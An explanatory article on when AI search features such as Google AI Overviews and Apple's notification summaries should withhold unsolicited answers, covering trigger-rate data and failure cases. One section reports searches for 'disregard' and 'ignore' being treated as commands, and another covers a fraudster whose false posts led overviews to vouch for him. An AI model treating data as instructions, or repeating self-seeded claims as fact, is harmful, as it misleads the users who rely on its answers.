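# When AI Features Should Stay Silent: Abstention in Answers Nobody Asked For

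## What is an unsolicited AI answer, and what does it mean for one to abstain?

An unsolicited AI answer is text that an AI system writes and shows to someone who did not ask an AI for it. The best-known example is Google's AI Overview, a summary that usually appears at the top of the search results page. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024 and a little over a year later reported more than two billion users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) calls it arguably the most consequential use of generative AI anywhere, because so many people see it without seeking it out. An AI system abstains when it gives no answer and leaves readers with whatever they would have had without one.

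Someone types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google, hoping for a list of gardening sites to choose from. (Google uses this example to explain its AI features to website owners.) Google may show advice labeled "AI Overview", written by a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in training. The advice comes with links to web pages. If the text is long, a "Show more" button opens the rest, and since May 2026 the reader can type a follow-up question underneath. The list of gardening sites appears below all of this.

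### Degrees of asking

The person with the weedy lawn did ask something, so "unsolicited" is a matter of degree. It depends on whether the person asked a question and whether they chose an AI to answer it.

In opt-in chat, a person chooses to open a chatbot and ask it something, such as by opening ChatGPT and typing "how do I get rid of dandelions?" Google Search has its own version, called AI Mode. Users have to click to enter it, although attaching a photo or file to a search takes them there automatically, according to *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for children.

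The same question typed into a search box is still a question, but it goes to a service that for decades returned links. Bare keywords are an even weaker request for an answer. "Lawn weeds" names only a topic, and the system has to guess whether the person wants to identify a plant or buy a herbicide. The least solicited case is a phone that rewrites a news alert before its owner has read it or typed anything, as Apple's notification summaries have done.

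Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, argues that people's habits in the middle of this range are changing. In remarks published by Michigan Public (2026), she described users typing longer questions in natural language and wanting "a mix of both" AI and the web. If she is right, a written answer would satisfy a growing share of searches. The searchers may not have wanted an AI to write it, though, and Xu and colleagues think many readers may not realise that one did. Google's system already responds to phrasing. In Xu and colleagues' sample of trending American searches, overviews appeared on 64.7% of those worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest. They suggest that inexperienced searchers, who may be more inclined to type whole questions, could therefore see more AI text than practised ones.

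Some newer products are hard to place on the scale. In *A new era for AI Search*, Google announced "information agents", which a subscriber instructs once, for example to watch for apartments that meet certain requirements, and which then send AI-written updates as listings appear. The subscriber doesn't request each update but did ask an AI to watch and told it what to look for, so the arrangement is closer to the chatbot than to the rewritten alert.

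An overview is also a default-on feature, meaning one that runs for everyone unless they turn it off or avoid it. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off. Users can avoid them by choosing a "Web" filter that shows just text links, but only after performing the search. Parents and schools can switch off Google's stand-alone Gemini chatbot, as Common Sense Media points out, but not the AI in Search.

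In November 2026, American schools tested how firm that default is. Google announced that schools declining its AI tools would also lose Google search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject* (2026). Los Angeles, a district of half a million students, then removed overviews from its school devices, probably with a third-party tool (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, 2026). By then, hundreds of Google employees had petitioned the company to let schools turn the AI off and keep the search engine.

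### How Google produces an AI Overview

Search engines gave default answers before language models wrote them. By 2014 they were showing featured snippets, which quoted a single high-ranking page word for word above the links. A snippet could mislead if the page was wrong or if the extract lost its context. An AI overview can mislead in the same ways, and the model may also write sentences that match nothing on the pages it cites.

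Google first decides whether to show an overview at all, a step it calls triggering. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews should appear where they add something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may leave them off breaking news. It also limits them on "data voids", which are uncommon or nonsensical searches for which the web holds little good material. Xu and colleagues note that Google publishes neither its criteria nor its thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them by running searches in bulk. Google's description also doesn't specify whether the system judges confidence from the search alone or from a finished draft. A check made before drafting can identify hard questions but not flaws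 in the answer itself.

Next, Google's ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from its index of the web, and the model uses those pages along with what it learned in training. The system may also run several related searches at once, a technique called query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google gives the examples "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", neither of which the person typed. Fan-out helps with broad questions, but the overview may end up answering somewhat different questions from the one in the search box.

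A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the summary. Google says it designed overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and that the requirement is stricter for "Your Money or Your Life" searches, where bad information could damage someone's health or finances.

Xu and colleagues found at least one source link in every overview they collected, with a median of eight. Of the domains cited in overviews, 29.8% did not appear among the first-page results for the same search. A reader who skips the overview and opens the ordinary results may therefore see different evidence, which makes those results a partly independent check on the summary.

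Last, Google places the overview above the other results, although advertisements sometimes appear higher. A person who came for links has to scroll past it.

### Ways of holding back

A system that doubts its answer can show nothing. On a search page, readers don't notice the missing answer because links fill the space, and they can't tell whether the system was unsure, Google had ruled out the topic, or an overview would have been useless. For seven searches, Xu and colleagues found a message in the page's code, hidden from the user, that no overview was available.

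At other times Google displays a message in place of the summary. In autumn 2025 Rhian Lubin, a reporter for *The Independent*, searched "is trump in cognitive decline" and got the line "An AI Overview is not available for this search." The same search about Joe Biden produced a summary. Had Google shown nothing for the Trump search, the difference would have been much harder to spot. Visible abstention therefore makes a provider easier to hold to account, and also exposes it to complaints that silent abstention would avoid.

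A system has several options between silence and a full answer. It can answer part of the question, for instance by explaining how to pull weeds by hand while leaving out how much herbicide is safe. It can also hedge, which means answering while stating a doubt, a condition or a limit. Google says that for many health and money searches, its overviews tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. Google's help page also gives a general warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but this applies to every overview, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones are unreliable.

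The system can also point to a source instead of giving its own explanation. When AI Mode launched in 2025, Google said the feature would generally return ordinary web results if confidence in the AI response was not high. This is unusual for a chatbot. A search page can omit the AI answer because it has other content to show, but a chatbot that returned an empty reply would look broken. It has to write something, and if it writes only "I don't know", the user gets nothing else.

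When a system withholds its answer, the user is left with the fallback, which is the search results for an overview or the original headline for a notification summary. When the system does answer, an overview pushes the search results down the page, whereas a notification summary replaces the headline until the user opens the alert.

A sound decision to abstain can also fail the user if the fallback is poor. Common Sense Media accepts that declining to generate "can be the right decision" on sensitive searches, and considers the crisis-support box in Google's traditional results safer than AI-written text. But when its testers, using accounts set up as children's, typed "I feel like I am a burden to my family" into AI Mode, they got only a list of links, some of them to forums where users discuss suicidal thoughts.

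### Measuring answers and silences

Suppose a search engine receives 100 searches, shows an AI answer on 60, abstains on the other 40, and gets 3 of the 60 answers wrong. Its coverage, the share of searches it answers, is 60%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the searches it answers, is 3/60, or 5%. The provider could also truthfully report that only 3% of all searches led to a wrong AI answer, but someone reading one of the 60 answers needs the 5% figure.

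Neither figure shows what users lost when the system abstained. Suppose it would have been right on 30 of the 40 searches it left unanswered. Answering everything would have given 87 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so abstaining avoided 10 errors but gave up 30 right answers. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and on what the fallback offered those 40 people.

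The threshold is how likely an answer must be to be correct before the system gives it. A separate component, here called a confidence gate, can enforce the threshold by blocking answers whose confidence scores fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, but it reduces selective risk only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

The system must also be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If it had put 95% confidence on each of its 60 answers, the expected number of errors would be 3. At 99% confidence the expected number would be 0.6, and 3 errors would suggest overconfidence, though 60 answers are too few to prove it. A 99% confidence threshold is of little use if answers scored at 99% are right only 95% of the time.

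For a real search engine, outsiders can usually observe only the trigger rate, the share of searches on which an AI answer appears. A low trigger rate may mean that AI answers often have nothing to add, rather than that the system is cautious. Google's *AI features and your website*, another guide for site owners, says that overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search", and so often do not trigger. For example, a person who types the name of their bank wants its website, and an overview would add nothing however certain the system was of its facts.

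A statement is grounded if the source cited for it supports it. (Google also uses "grounding" for the retrieval technique itself.) Xu and colleagues describe an overview that said tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. That statement was ungrounded, though it may have been true. A grounded statement can also be false if it accurately repeats a mistake from the cited page. Checking an answer against its sources therefore catches only some of its errors.

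### Should the standard differ when nobody asked?

The question is whether the threshold for an unsolicited answer should be higher than the threshold for an answer in opt-in chat. One reason to set it higher is that searchers already have the links they came for, so they lose less when the AI stays silent than a chat user who gets no answer. They also did not choose to rely on an AI, and may not know that they are doing so.

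Google's position also has merit. A person who types a full question into a search box plausibly wants it answered, and Google says that overviews are most useful for complex questions that used to take several searches. Without an overview, the reader has to do those searches. The linked pages can be wrong too, and if the ones a searcher would open are worse than the summary, a stricter threshold for showing it leaves that person more likely to be misinformed. Whether a stricter threshold is better therefore depends partly on how often the overviews are wrong, how good the linked pages are, and what readers do when an answer they never requested is the first thing on the page.

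## When do search engines now show or withhold AI answers?

Google shows an AI Overview when it expects one to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the overview's quality, but Google doesn't define quality. When Google reviews overviews, it looks at length, format and clarity as well as factuality, so it can have high confidence in an overview's quality without thinking it very likely to be true.

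Google's position on fast-changing topics is less clear. In March 2025 it warned that overviews might not appear where "up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical", such as breaking stories. Two months later, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) repeated the rest of the rule without that warning. Google also dropped a similar remark about AI Mode. Xu and colleagues still list "rapidly evolving" topics among the exclusions and cite Google for the phrase. Neither version contains it, though a later one may. Southern (2026) reports in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that by August 2026 Top Stories, Google's box of current news articles, had begun to appear inside overviews.

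Google says that AI Mode, its opt-in product, gives an AI answer to "far more queries" than AI Overviews do, and expects it to answer still more as confidence improves. Google attributes the difference to AI Mode's more advanced models and doesn't mention a lower threshold for people who opted in.

### Measuring the trigger rate from outside

Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google Trends listed as popular or rising in the United States, in 19 categories. A program entered each one into Google from a server in Northern Virginia, using a browser with no history or cookies. Of the 55,393 searches it ran, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview.

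Many searches trended on several days, so the sample contains only 32,608 different ones. Weighting each of those equally raises the rate to 16.0%. The rates by category below do not include that adjustment.

| Category | Searches | With an overview | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies & Leisure | 1,185 | 546 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 622 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 74 | 26.6% |
| Business & Finance | 3,360 | 880 | 26.2% |
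| Food & Drink | 289 | 71 | 24.6% |
| Technology | 464 | 86 | 18.5% |
| Jobs & Education | 252 | 43 | 17.1% |
| Entertainment | 8,251 | 1,348 | 16.3% |
| Shopping | 158 | 23 | 14.6% |
| Autos & Vehicles | 138 | 19 | 13.8% |
| Other | 2,957 | 405 | 13.7% |
| Pets & Animals | 45 | 6 | 13.3% |
| Games | 778 | 80 | 10.3% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 2,782 | 9.8% |
| Law & Government | 2,924 | 280 | 9.6% |
| Travel & Transport | 265 | 23 | 8.7% |
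| Politics | 2,166 | 162 | 7.5% |
| Climate | 1,735 | 128 | 7.4% |
| Beauty & Fashion | 142 | 5 | 3.5% |
| All | 55,393 | 7,583 | 13.7% |

Some of these rates rest on very few searches. Five more overviews would have doubled the figure for Beauty & Fashion.

The wording of a search mattered as well as its topic. AI answers appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches, based on a simple test that counted a search as a question if it began with one of 15 words, such as "how" or "did". Among the questions, the rate was 84.3% for "how", 73.4% for "why", 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did".

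Questions also tend to be longer, and longer searches triggered more overviews. But questions still triggered more overviews than other searches of similar length. For five-word searches, the rate was 66.4% for questions and 18.5% for non-questions. For searches of six words or more, the rates were 66.9% and 38.7%. The rates for questions were calculated by subtracting the non-questions from the totals that Xu and colleagues give for each length.

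### What outsiders can infer about the rule

Xu and colleagues consider the low rates for Politics and for Law & Government consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. They may be right, but the category rates are weak evidence. Sports had almost the same rate as Law & Government, and Google has no obvious reason to be cautious about sports. The researchers also don't break the categories down by wording. If political searches trend mostly as bare names, and health searches more often as questions, Politics would have a lower rate than Health even if Google had no special policy on politics.

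Searches that differ only in their subject are more informative. But a single pair, such as Lubin's searches about Trump and Biden, can't show whether Google has a general rule or has blocked a particular phrase, because Google has removed overviews from individual searches after press reports. A larger study by the marketing-software company SE Ranking supports the idea of topic rules. It found that Google avoided overviews on elections, mental health and specific medications, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Avoid Political Content, New Data Shows*.

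The high rate for Health doesn't contradict Google's rule. Google promises stricter sourcing for health searches, which is different from promising silence.

The differences between question words suggest that much of the withholding has little to do with low confidence. A "who" question often has a one-word answer, which should be easier to get right than an explanation of how something works. If confidence alone decided whether an overview appeared, "who" questions might trigger more overviews than "how" questions. The opposite result fits Google's other condition, since the ordinary results may already answer a simple lookup. However, trending questions are an imperfect test of this because a "did" question may concern an event that is still unfolding.

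Google also shows overviews for some searches whose correct answer can change within minutes. Xu and colleagues found them on "weather today" and "school closings for tomorrow". The overall trigger rate also rose well above average on two of the three busiest days in their sample, to 22.3% on March 16, after the Oscars, and 32.1% on April 2, around the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Both events were scheduled long in advance, so journalists had already published plenty about them. The results may not show how Google handles an unexpected disaster, when less has been published.

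Google is fairly consistent about which searches get an overview, even though the overview's text and sources almost always change. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of consecutive observations of the same search on different days. In 95.9% of the pairs, an overview appeared both times or neither time, compared with about 76% if overviews appeared at random on 13.7% of searches. When both searches produced an overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs, and the set of cited pages in 0.24%.

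So the model keeps writing new answers from new sources, while the decision to show one hardly changes. This is consistent with Google deciding mainly from the search itself, before it has a draft to inspect. But the same pattern would appear if Google checked the finished draft and almost every draft for a given search passed.

The rates also can't show whether Google withholds overviews in the right places. Across the 19 categories, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often overviews appeared and how well the cited sources supported them.

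### Why other studies find higher rates

Other researchers have reported overviews on about 42% of real users' searches, 60% of tracked keywords and 96% of health questions. These figures and the 13.7% can all be correct because they describe different sets of searches.

Sports searches explain little of the difference, even though they made up 51% of the trending sample and had a low trigger rate. Without them, the overall rate would be 17.8%. If all 19 categories had equal weight, it would be 17.2%.

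The wording of searches accounts for more of the gap. Only 7.6% of the trending searches were questions. If half of them had been, and the trigger rates for questions and other searches had stayed the same, overviews would have appeared on 37% of the sample. To reach 42% this way, 59% of searches would have to be questions, which seems high for ordinary use. The rest of the gap probably comes from what people search for when they aren't following the news. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that trending searches may underrepresent rare or less time-sensitive ones, such as how to remove a particular stain. People have had years to publish explanations on those topics, which a model can summarise.

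Tracked keywords are search terms that marketers monitor to see how websites rank. Marketers choose terms that might bring visitors to a site, and a tracking study usually counts each term once, however many people search for it. A rate of 60% therefore means that 60% of the tracked terms produced an overview, which may differ from the share of all searches that produce one.

The health figure comes from a sample made up entirely of questions, whereas Xu and colleagues' Health category contained only 278 trending searches, worded in any way. SE Ranking's figure falls between the two, with overviews on 50% of "Your Money or Your Life" topics. Legal searches triggered them most often. In the trending sample, Law & Government was below average, perhaps because people search differently about a legal story in the news than about a legal problem of their own.

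The 42% figure is the most useful measure of how often the public sees these answers, because it comes from searches people actually made. Someone with a medical question should expect a rate closer to 96%. The date of each figure also matters, because Google keeps changing the system.

### Withholding answers that are accurate

Google was deciding when not to answer well before it had AI Overviews. In August 2022, it described a change to featured snippets. For the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", Google had displayed the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, which seemed to accept that Snoopy killed him. Google said it had trained its systems to detect false premises better, and that snippets now appeared 40% less often in such cases.

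A threshold on factual confidence would not have caught this error, because a system could be 99% sure of the date and still mislead the reader by giving it. The system has to check the question as well. The 40% figure implies that 60% of the earlier snippets on these questions still appeared. It is also hard to interpret because Google didn't report how many useful snippets it lost on questions that only looked odd.

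Google announced two related measures in the same post. Its systems would check whether other high-quality sources agreed with the phrase displayed in large type above a snippet. When Google lacked high confidence in the results as a whole, it would display a notice that there weren't "many great results for this search", with the links still available below. Unlike the general warning that AI can make mistakes, this notice appears only on searches that Google considers doubtful.

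In November 2026 Google announced "Guided Learning" in Search for student accounts (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). If a student pastes in a physics problem, Search will offer prompts for working through it instead of going straight to the answer. Google planned to start with a pilot in selected American schools that month (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). The change responds to students' use of Search for homework. When Common Sense Media tested the AI features in ordinary Google Search, they completed all 180 of its homework assignments (*What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*). Search may be certain of the answer, and the student may have asked for it directly, but Google is withholding it for another reason, which is that reading it would defeat the purpose of the homework.

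### What readers can control

People who want a stricter standard than Google's for showing AI overviews have few options beyond the "Web" filter. Google compares overviews to knowledge panels, the boxes of facts beside some results, which users also can't turn off. In October 2026, *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) still offered only two partial workarounds.

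Search engines seem technically able to withhold AI answers. An academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) argues that the answers can be disabled on the results page, and Los Angeles schools have removed them from their own devices. Google's best argument for keeping them on is that people like them. Google reports that people who use AI overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results, but a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no improvement in satisfaction.

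Schools that block AI will lose access to Google search early in 2027, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*. Google will switch off Search and its Gemini tools for school students' accounts until an administrator turns them on, and describes this as "more choice, not less". Students still get search results when Google's own system withholds an AI answer, but not when their school declines the AI.

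Website owners are gaining a way to opt out of AI overviews, which readers lack. During Xu and colleagues' study, publishers could keep their pages out of overviews only with settings that also affected how those pages appeared in ordinary results. Southern reports that by August 2026 Google was introducing a separate opt-out from its AI search features. If many good sites use it, overviews will have fewer good sources to draw on, and a cautious system should then withhold them more often.

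Other search engines have given users more control. In May 2024 the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reported that Microsoft's Bing let users turn off AI responses. DuckDuckGo has offered a setting for how often AI answers appear. This lets users state a preference that Google would have to guess, although someone who wants fewer answers may want different ones removed than someone who wants safer answers. Kagi, a subscription search engine, has supplied AI answers on request. Users who ask for an answer know that an AI wrote it and have already decided that the links may not be enough.

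## How have unsolicited answers gone wrong?

Google adopted several of its rules for withholding AI Overviews in late May 2024, about two weeks after the feature launched in the United States, when screenshots of absurd answers spread across social media. That episode and four later ones involve different kinds of error, so a check that would have stopped one would often have missed the others. All five became known because users, journalists, charities or investigators noticed them, so they don't show how often overviews are wrong.

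### Jokes taken as advice

In the most famous AI search answer of May 2024, Google advised people to put non-toxic glue in their pizza. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that another answer suggested eating one to three rocks a day, and traced it to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Users also found advice to put gasoline in spaghetti.

Google's *AI Overviews*, an explanation published at the end of the month, says that practically no one had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any website discussed the question seriously. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the overview linked to that page. The answer was grounded in the article, so a check against its source would have passed it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where someone had posted it as a joke.

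Different checks would have stopped these two answers. The rocks question is nonsensical, so the system could have stayed silent before drafting anything. But the question about cheese sliding off pizza is sensible, so the system could have blocked the glue answer only by detecting that a forum joke is poor support for advice about food.

General knowledge might have prevented both answers, since a language model asked directly whether people should eat rocks would very probably answer no. Google's rule that web results must support an overview should keep a model from inventing facts, but it helps little when the only relevant page is a joke.

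Before launch, Google had tested the feature on samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic, and had asked testers to try to make it fail. By Google's account, overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Tests on typical searches would rarely include a question that almost nobody had asked. Google also pointed out that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

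Google then made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited satire, and reduced its use of forum posts and other user-written content where they might mislead. It also restricted overviews on searches where they weren't helpful, and added further limits for health searches. Google described these as broad updates rather than repairs to individual searches. It reported finding policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million different searches that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or similarly unacceptable content, and many false answers would not count.

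The glue advice soon came back. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a finding by the technology site *The Verge* that a search for how much glue to add to pizza still produced it. The overview now cited a *Business Insider* article about the original mistake. Limiting forum posts could not have prevented this, because the source was a news outlet. *Business Insider* had repeated the advice only to report that it was wrong, so the system also needed to check whether the page it cited endorsed the claim.

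### A false headline under the BBC's name

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its devices, can combine several notifications from one app into a single AI-written summary. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. Police had arrested Mangione on suspicion of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had.

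Apple's AI-generated summary of BBC news falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The feature had reached British users only 48 hours earlier, according to TechSpot. The BBC complained to Apple. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* noted that nobody outside the company knew how many people had seen the summary. Those who saw it hadn't asked for it, and they had good reason to think the BBC had written it.

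Summaries distorted other news alerts in similar ways. One turned a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested", an example the programmer Willison relayed in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes another that called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer".

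Headlines are unusually risky to shorten because editors have already cut the unnecessary words. A long article usually repeats its main point, so a summary can lose a sentence and still get the story right, but a headline makes its point only once. Dropping the word "warrant" can turn a court's request for an arrest into a report that the arrest has happened, and dropping "anti-" reverses a campaigner's position.

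The model also has very little information. If it receives only the alert, it can't check the article to see whether the arrest has happened. Apple's format makes the task harder by combining several alerts into one short text. If two of them concern the same story, the model has to infer how they relate from a few words. Willison understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries. A larger one might make fewer mistakes, but it could not recover facts that the alert left out.

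In this case the source was right and the AI text was unsupported, the reverse of the rocks answer. Checking each statement in the summary against the original alerts could have caught the error. A cruder rule against summarising text that is already short would have prevented it. Readers would have lost little, because they would have seen the original headline, which an editor had written to be understood at a glance. Apple has a better case for summarising forty messages from a group chat, which nobody has condensed and which take time to read.

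Willison concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. No editor could review summaries that a phone generates only for its owner, so in practice Apple had to either check them automatically or not show them. A journalism trade body urged Apple to remove the feature. In January 2025 Apple suspended all summaries for news apps, including accurate ones.

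News summaries returned with iOS 26, the version of the iPhone's operating system that Apple released in September 2025. Apple now labels them as summaries and warns users in red that summarising may change a headline's meaning. Like Google's general warning about AI mistakes, this doesn't identify which summaries are false. During set-up, owners now choose which kinds of notification they want summarised, with news as a separate choice. This is closer to opt-in than the earlier approach of turning summaries on by default, but a person who agrees once during set-up still doesn't request any particular summary.

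### Liver-test ranges without a patient

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that Google answered the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with masses of numbers and little context, and made no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts told the newspaper that seriously ill people could conclude that their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

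Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, identified two further problems with the overviews, according to *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a *Guardian* article reprinted in the *Irish Examiner*. A liver function test is a collection of blood tests, and readers could easily miss that the numbers in bold might not be for the tests they had taken. The overviews also failed to warn that a person with serious liver disease can get normal results.

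Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). Google and the charity could both be right, because a range can be accurate for some patients and still mislead the person reading it. A system that scores only the accuracy of the numbers will miss this.

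Google removed the overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". *The Guardian* then typed "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", and overviews appeared for both. Blocking particular wordings doesn't cover people who phrase the question differently, such as a patient who copies the abbreviation from a test report. Google said it would review the new examples. It left up overviews about cancer and mental health that the newspaper had also criticised, saying they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice.

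Where Google did remove the overview, Gizmodo found short excerpts from ordinary search results in its place. Like the overview, an excerpt can give a range without saying whom it applies to. So the removal protected patients only if the excerpts were better or people opened the pages they came from.

When the right answer depends on something about the reader that the search doesn't reveal, a hedged answer may serve patients better than silence. Google could tell people to use the range their own laboratory printed beside the result, and add that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease. Silence would leave out that second point, which Hebditch had criticised the overviews for omitting.

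The correction was slow. The British Liver Trust (2026) noticed the problem in early 2025, about a year before Google removed the two overviews, although Google may have learned of it later. A report on AI search results, with contributions from 70 health organisations, followed in May 2025 but was not made public until January 2026. The charity welcomed the removals but warned that a differently worded question could still produce a misleading answer, as *The Guardian* had found.

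By November 2026 the charity, now called Liver UK, had joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in signing an open letter asking Britain's AI minister for regulation. According to Liver UK (2026), the signatories want safety standards for AI health information, with trusted British sources, directions to support services and monitoring of the effects on patients. Most of these demands concern what an answer should contain, and a standard could meet them without specifying when no answer should appear.

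### Searches treated as messages

In May 2026, when people searched Google for "disregard" to find out what it meant, AI Overviews responded as if the word were an instruction. One overview quoted by Futurism read, "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Searches for "cancel" and "ignore" produced similar text, and a search for "love me" produced a declaration of love. In June, a user searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and was told that "the feeling is mutual". *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) reports similar results from trying the same phrase and others like it.

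The likely cause is that a language model receives its instructions and the material to work on as one stream of text. Unless the surrounding text makes clear that "disregard" is a search term, a model trained for conversation may treat it as a command. Google's account is consistent with this. A spokesperson told Engadget that overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon (*Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore*, 2026). In June, Google's head of search confirmed that the system had treated "ignore" as a command, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026).

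Some coverage linked the errors to a redesign of Search that Google announced the same week. The redesign may have made the errors more common, but Futurism also reported that the problem had lasted more than a week, which suggests it began before the announcement.

The harm was slight compared with bad medical advice, but the AI text replaced something better. 9to5Google explains that searching for a single word used to bring up a definition, either in Google's dictionary box or in a featured snippet. Engadget's staff instead found an AI reply and a lot of blank space, with links to online dictionaries further down. The failure was also intermittent. In a private browsing window, one attempt produced the usual definition and another the AI reply, so someone checking a complaint might have seen nothing wrong.

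These replies would make more sense in opt-in chat, where someone who types "you mean a lot to me" expects a response. Mehta did this with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three were more reserved than the overviews had been. The replies were a problem on the search page because the person hadn't addressed anyone. Google could have checked whether the search needed an answer at all, and its existing definition box was the obvious alternative for a single dictionary word. Checking the finished draft would also have worked, because "I love you" doesn't summarise any web page.

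The single-word problem was brief, according to PPC Land (2026), but on June 15 Mehta was still waiting for the conversational replies to be fixed. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that overviews often appeared when Google could find no matching pages or suspected a typing error. One included the words "your message might have been a typo". That may help someone who has mistyped and would otherwise see an empty page. But Google had announced in May 2024 that it was getting better at keeping overviews off nonsensical searches, and here the system generated one even though it had identified the search as probably nonsense.

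### A false identity repeated as fact

In August 2026 American prosecutors charged two men with defrauding women whom one of them had met, mostly through dating apps. They allege that he posed as a professional football player and wealthy investor, while the other man posed as his financial adviser. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) put the takings at about $1.3 million and the number of known victims at 26. By September 20 the FBI was alleging more than 60 victims, according to *FBI Alleges 35 Additional Victims in Fraud Case Against Fake 49ers Player* (Ruskin, 2026). The law presumes both men innocent.

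*How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) quotes an FBI agent's affidavit about a man who posed as an NFL player. The agent wrote that, because of the man's false social media posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a real player. Investigators who searched for his name in January 2026 sometimes got the same result.

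The affidavit doesn't mention AI Overviews by name. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that detail after reviewing an Instagram story in which the man showed an overview describing him as a player. "That's not me, that's Google," he told viewers, according to Revolt. He presented the overview as independent confirmation, although it repeated what he had written about himself.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports from the court documents that some of the women had become suspicious and gone online to check. For them, a false AI answer did more damage than silence, since it could dispel a well-founded doubt. It is unclear from the word "occasionally" how many of them saw such an answer, and the false posts alone might have convinced some of them.

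The system seems to have mistaken one man's claims, repeated on several websites, for agreement between several sources. Jason Friedman, whose company measures how visible financial advisers are in AI search, told Cohen that consistency is "basically the only proxy these systems have for legitimacy". Friedman sells services in this market and probably overstates the point, since Google also ranks pages by quality. In 2022, Google described a check for whether other high-quality sources agree with a snippet, but it would help only if those sources didn't all depend on the same man.

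The ordinary search results contained better evidence. A screenshot in the criminal complaint shows a link to the team's official roster among links to the man's social media profiles. A searcher who opened the roster could have seen that his name was missing. An AI system could make the same check for any claim that an official list can settle, such as whether someone is a registered financial adviser, and withhold the claim if the name isn't there. A lack of independent coverage should also count against such a claim, because professional players appear in match reports and statistics.

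Cohen reports no change by Google in response to the case. Google's 2024 limits on user-written content were meant for misleading advice and may not cover statements about who someone is.

### Which failures would a confidence score miss?

Outsiders don't know what confidence scores these five answers received, if any, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each error arose. That inference also depends on what the score measures. A score based on how well an answer matches its sources would have been high for the advice to eat rocks. A score that also drew on the model's general knowledge might have been low, but that knowledge wouldn't help with an answer about a man who didn't appear in the model's training data.

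| Failure type | Case | Check that could have kept the AI silent | Would a confidence score miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a question | "Ignore" and "you mean a lot to me" | Decide whether the search calls for an answer, and require support from a web page | Yes. A friendly reply is neither correct nor incorrect. |
| Unreliable source | Glue on pizza and eating rocks | Judge whether the page is serious and whether it endorses the claim | Yes, if the score measures only agreement with the source. General knowledge might catch it. |
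| Missing personal context | Liver-test ranges | Ask whether the answer depends on facts about the reader that the search leaves out | Yes. The numbers can be accurate and still be wrong for the reader. |
| Too little input | The false BBC headline | Leave short alerts alone, or compare each statement with the original | Probably not, if the score tests whether the alert supports the summary. |
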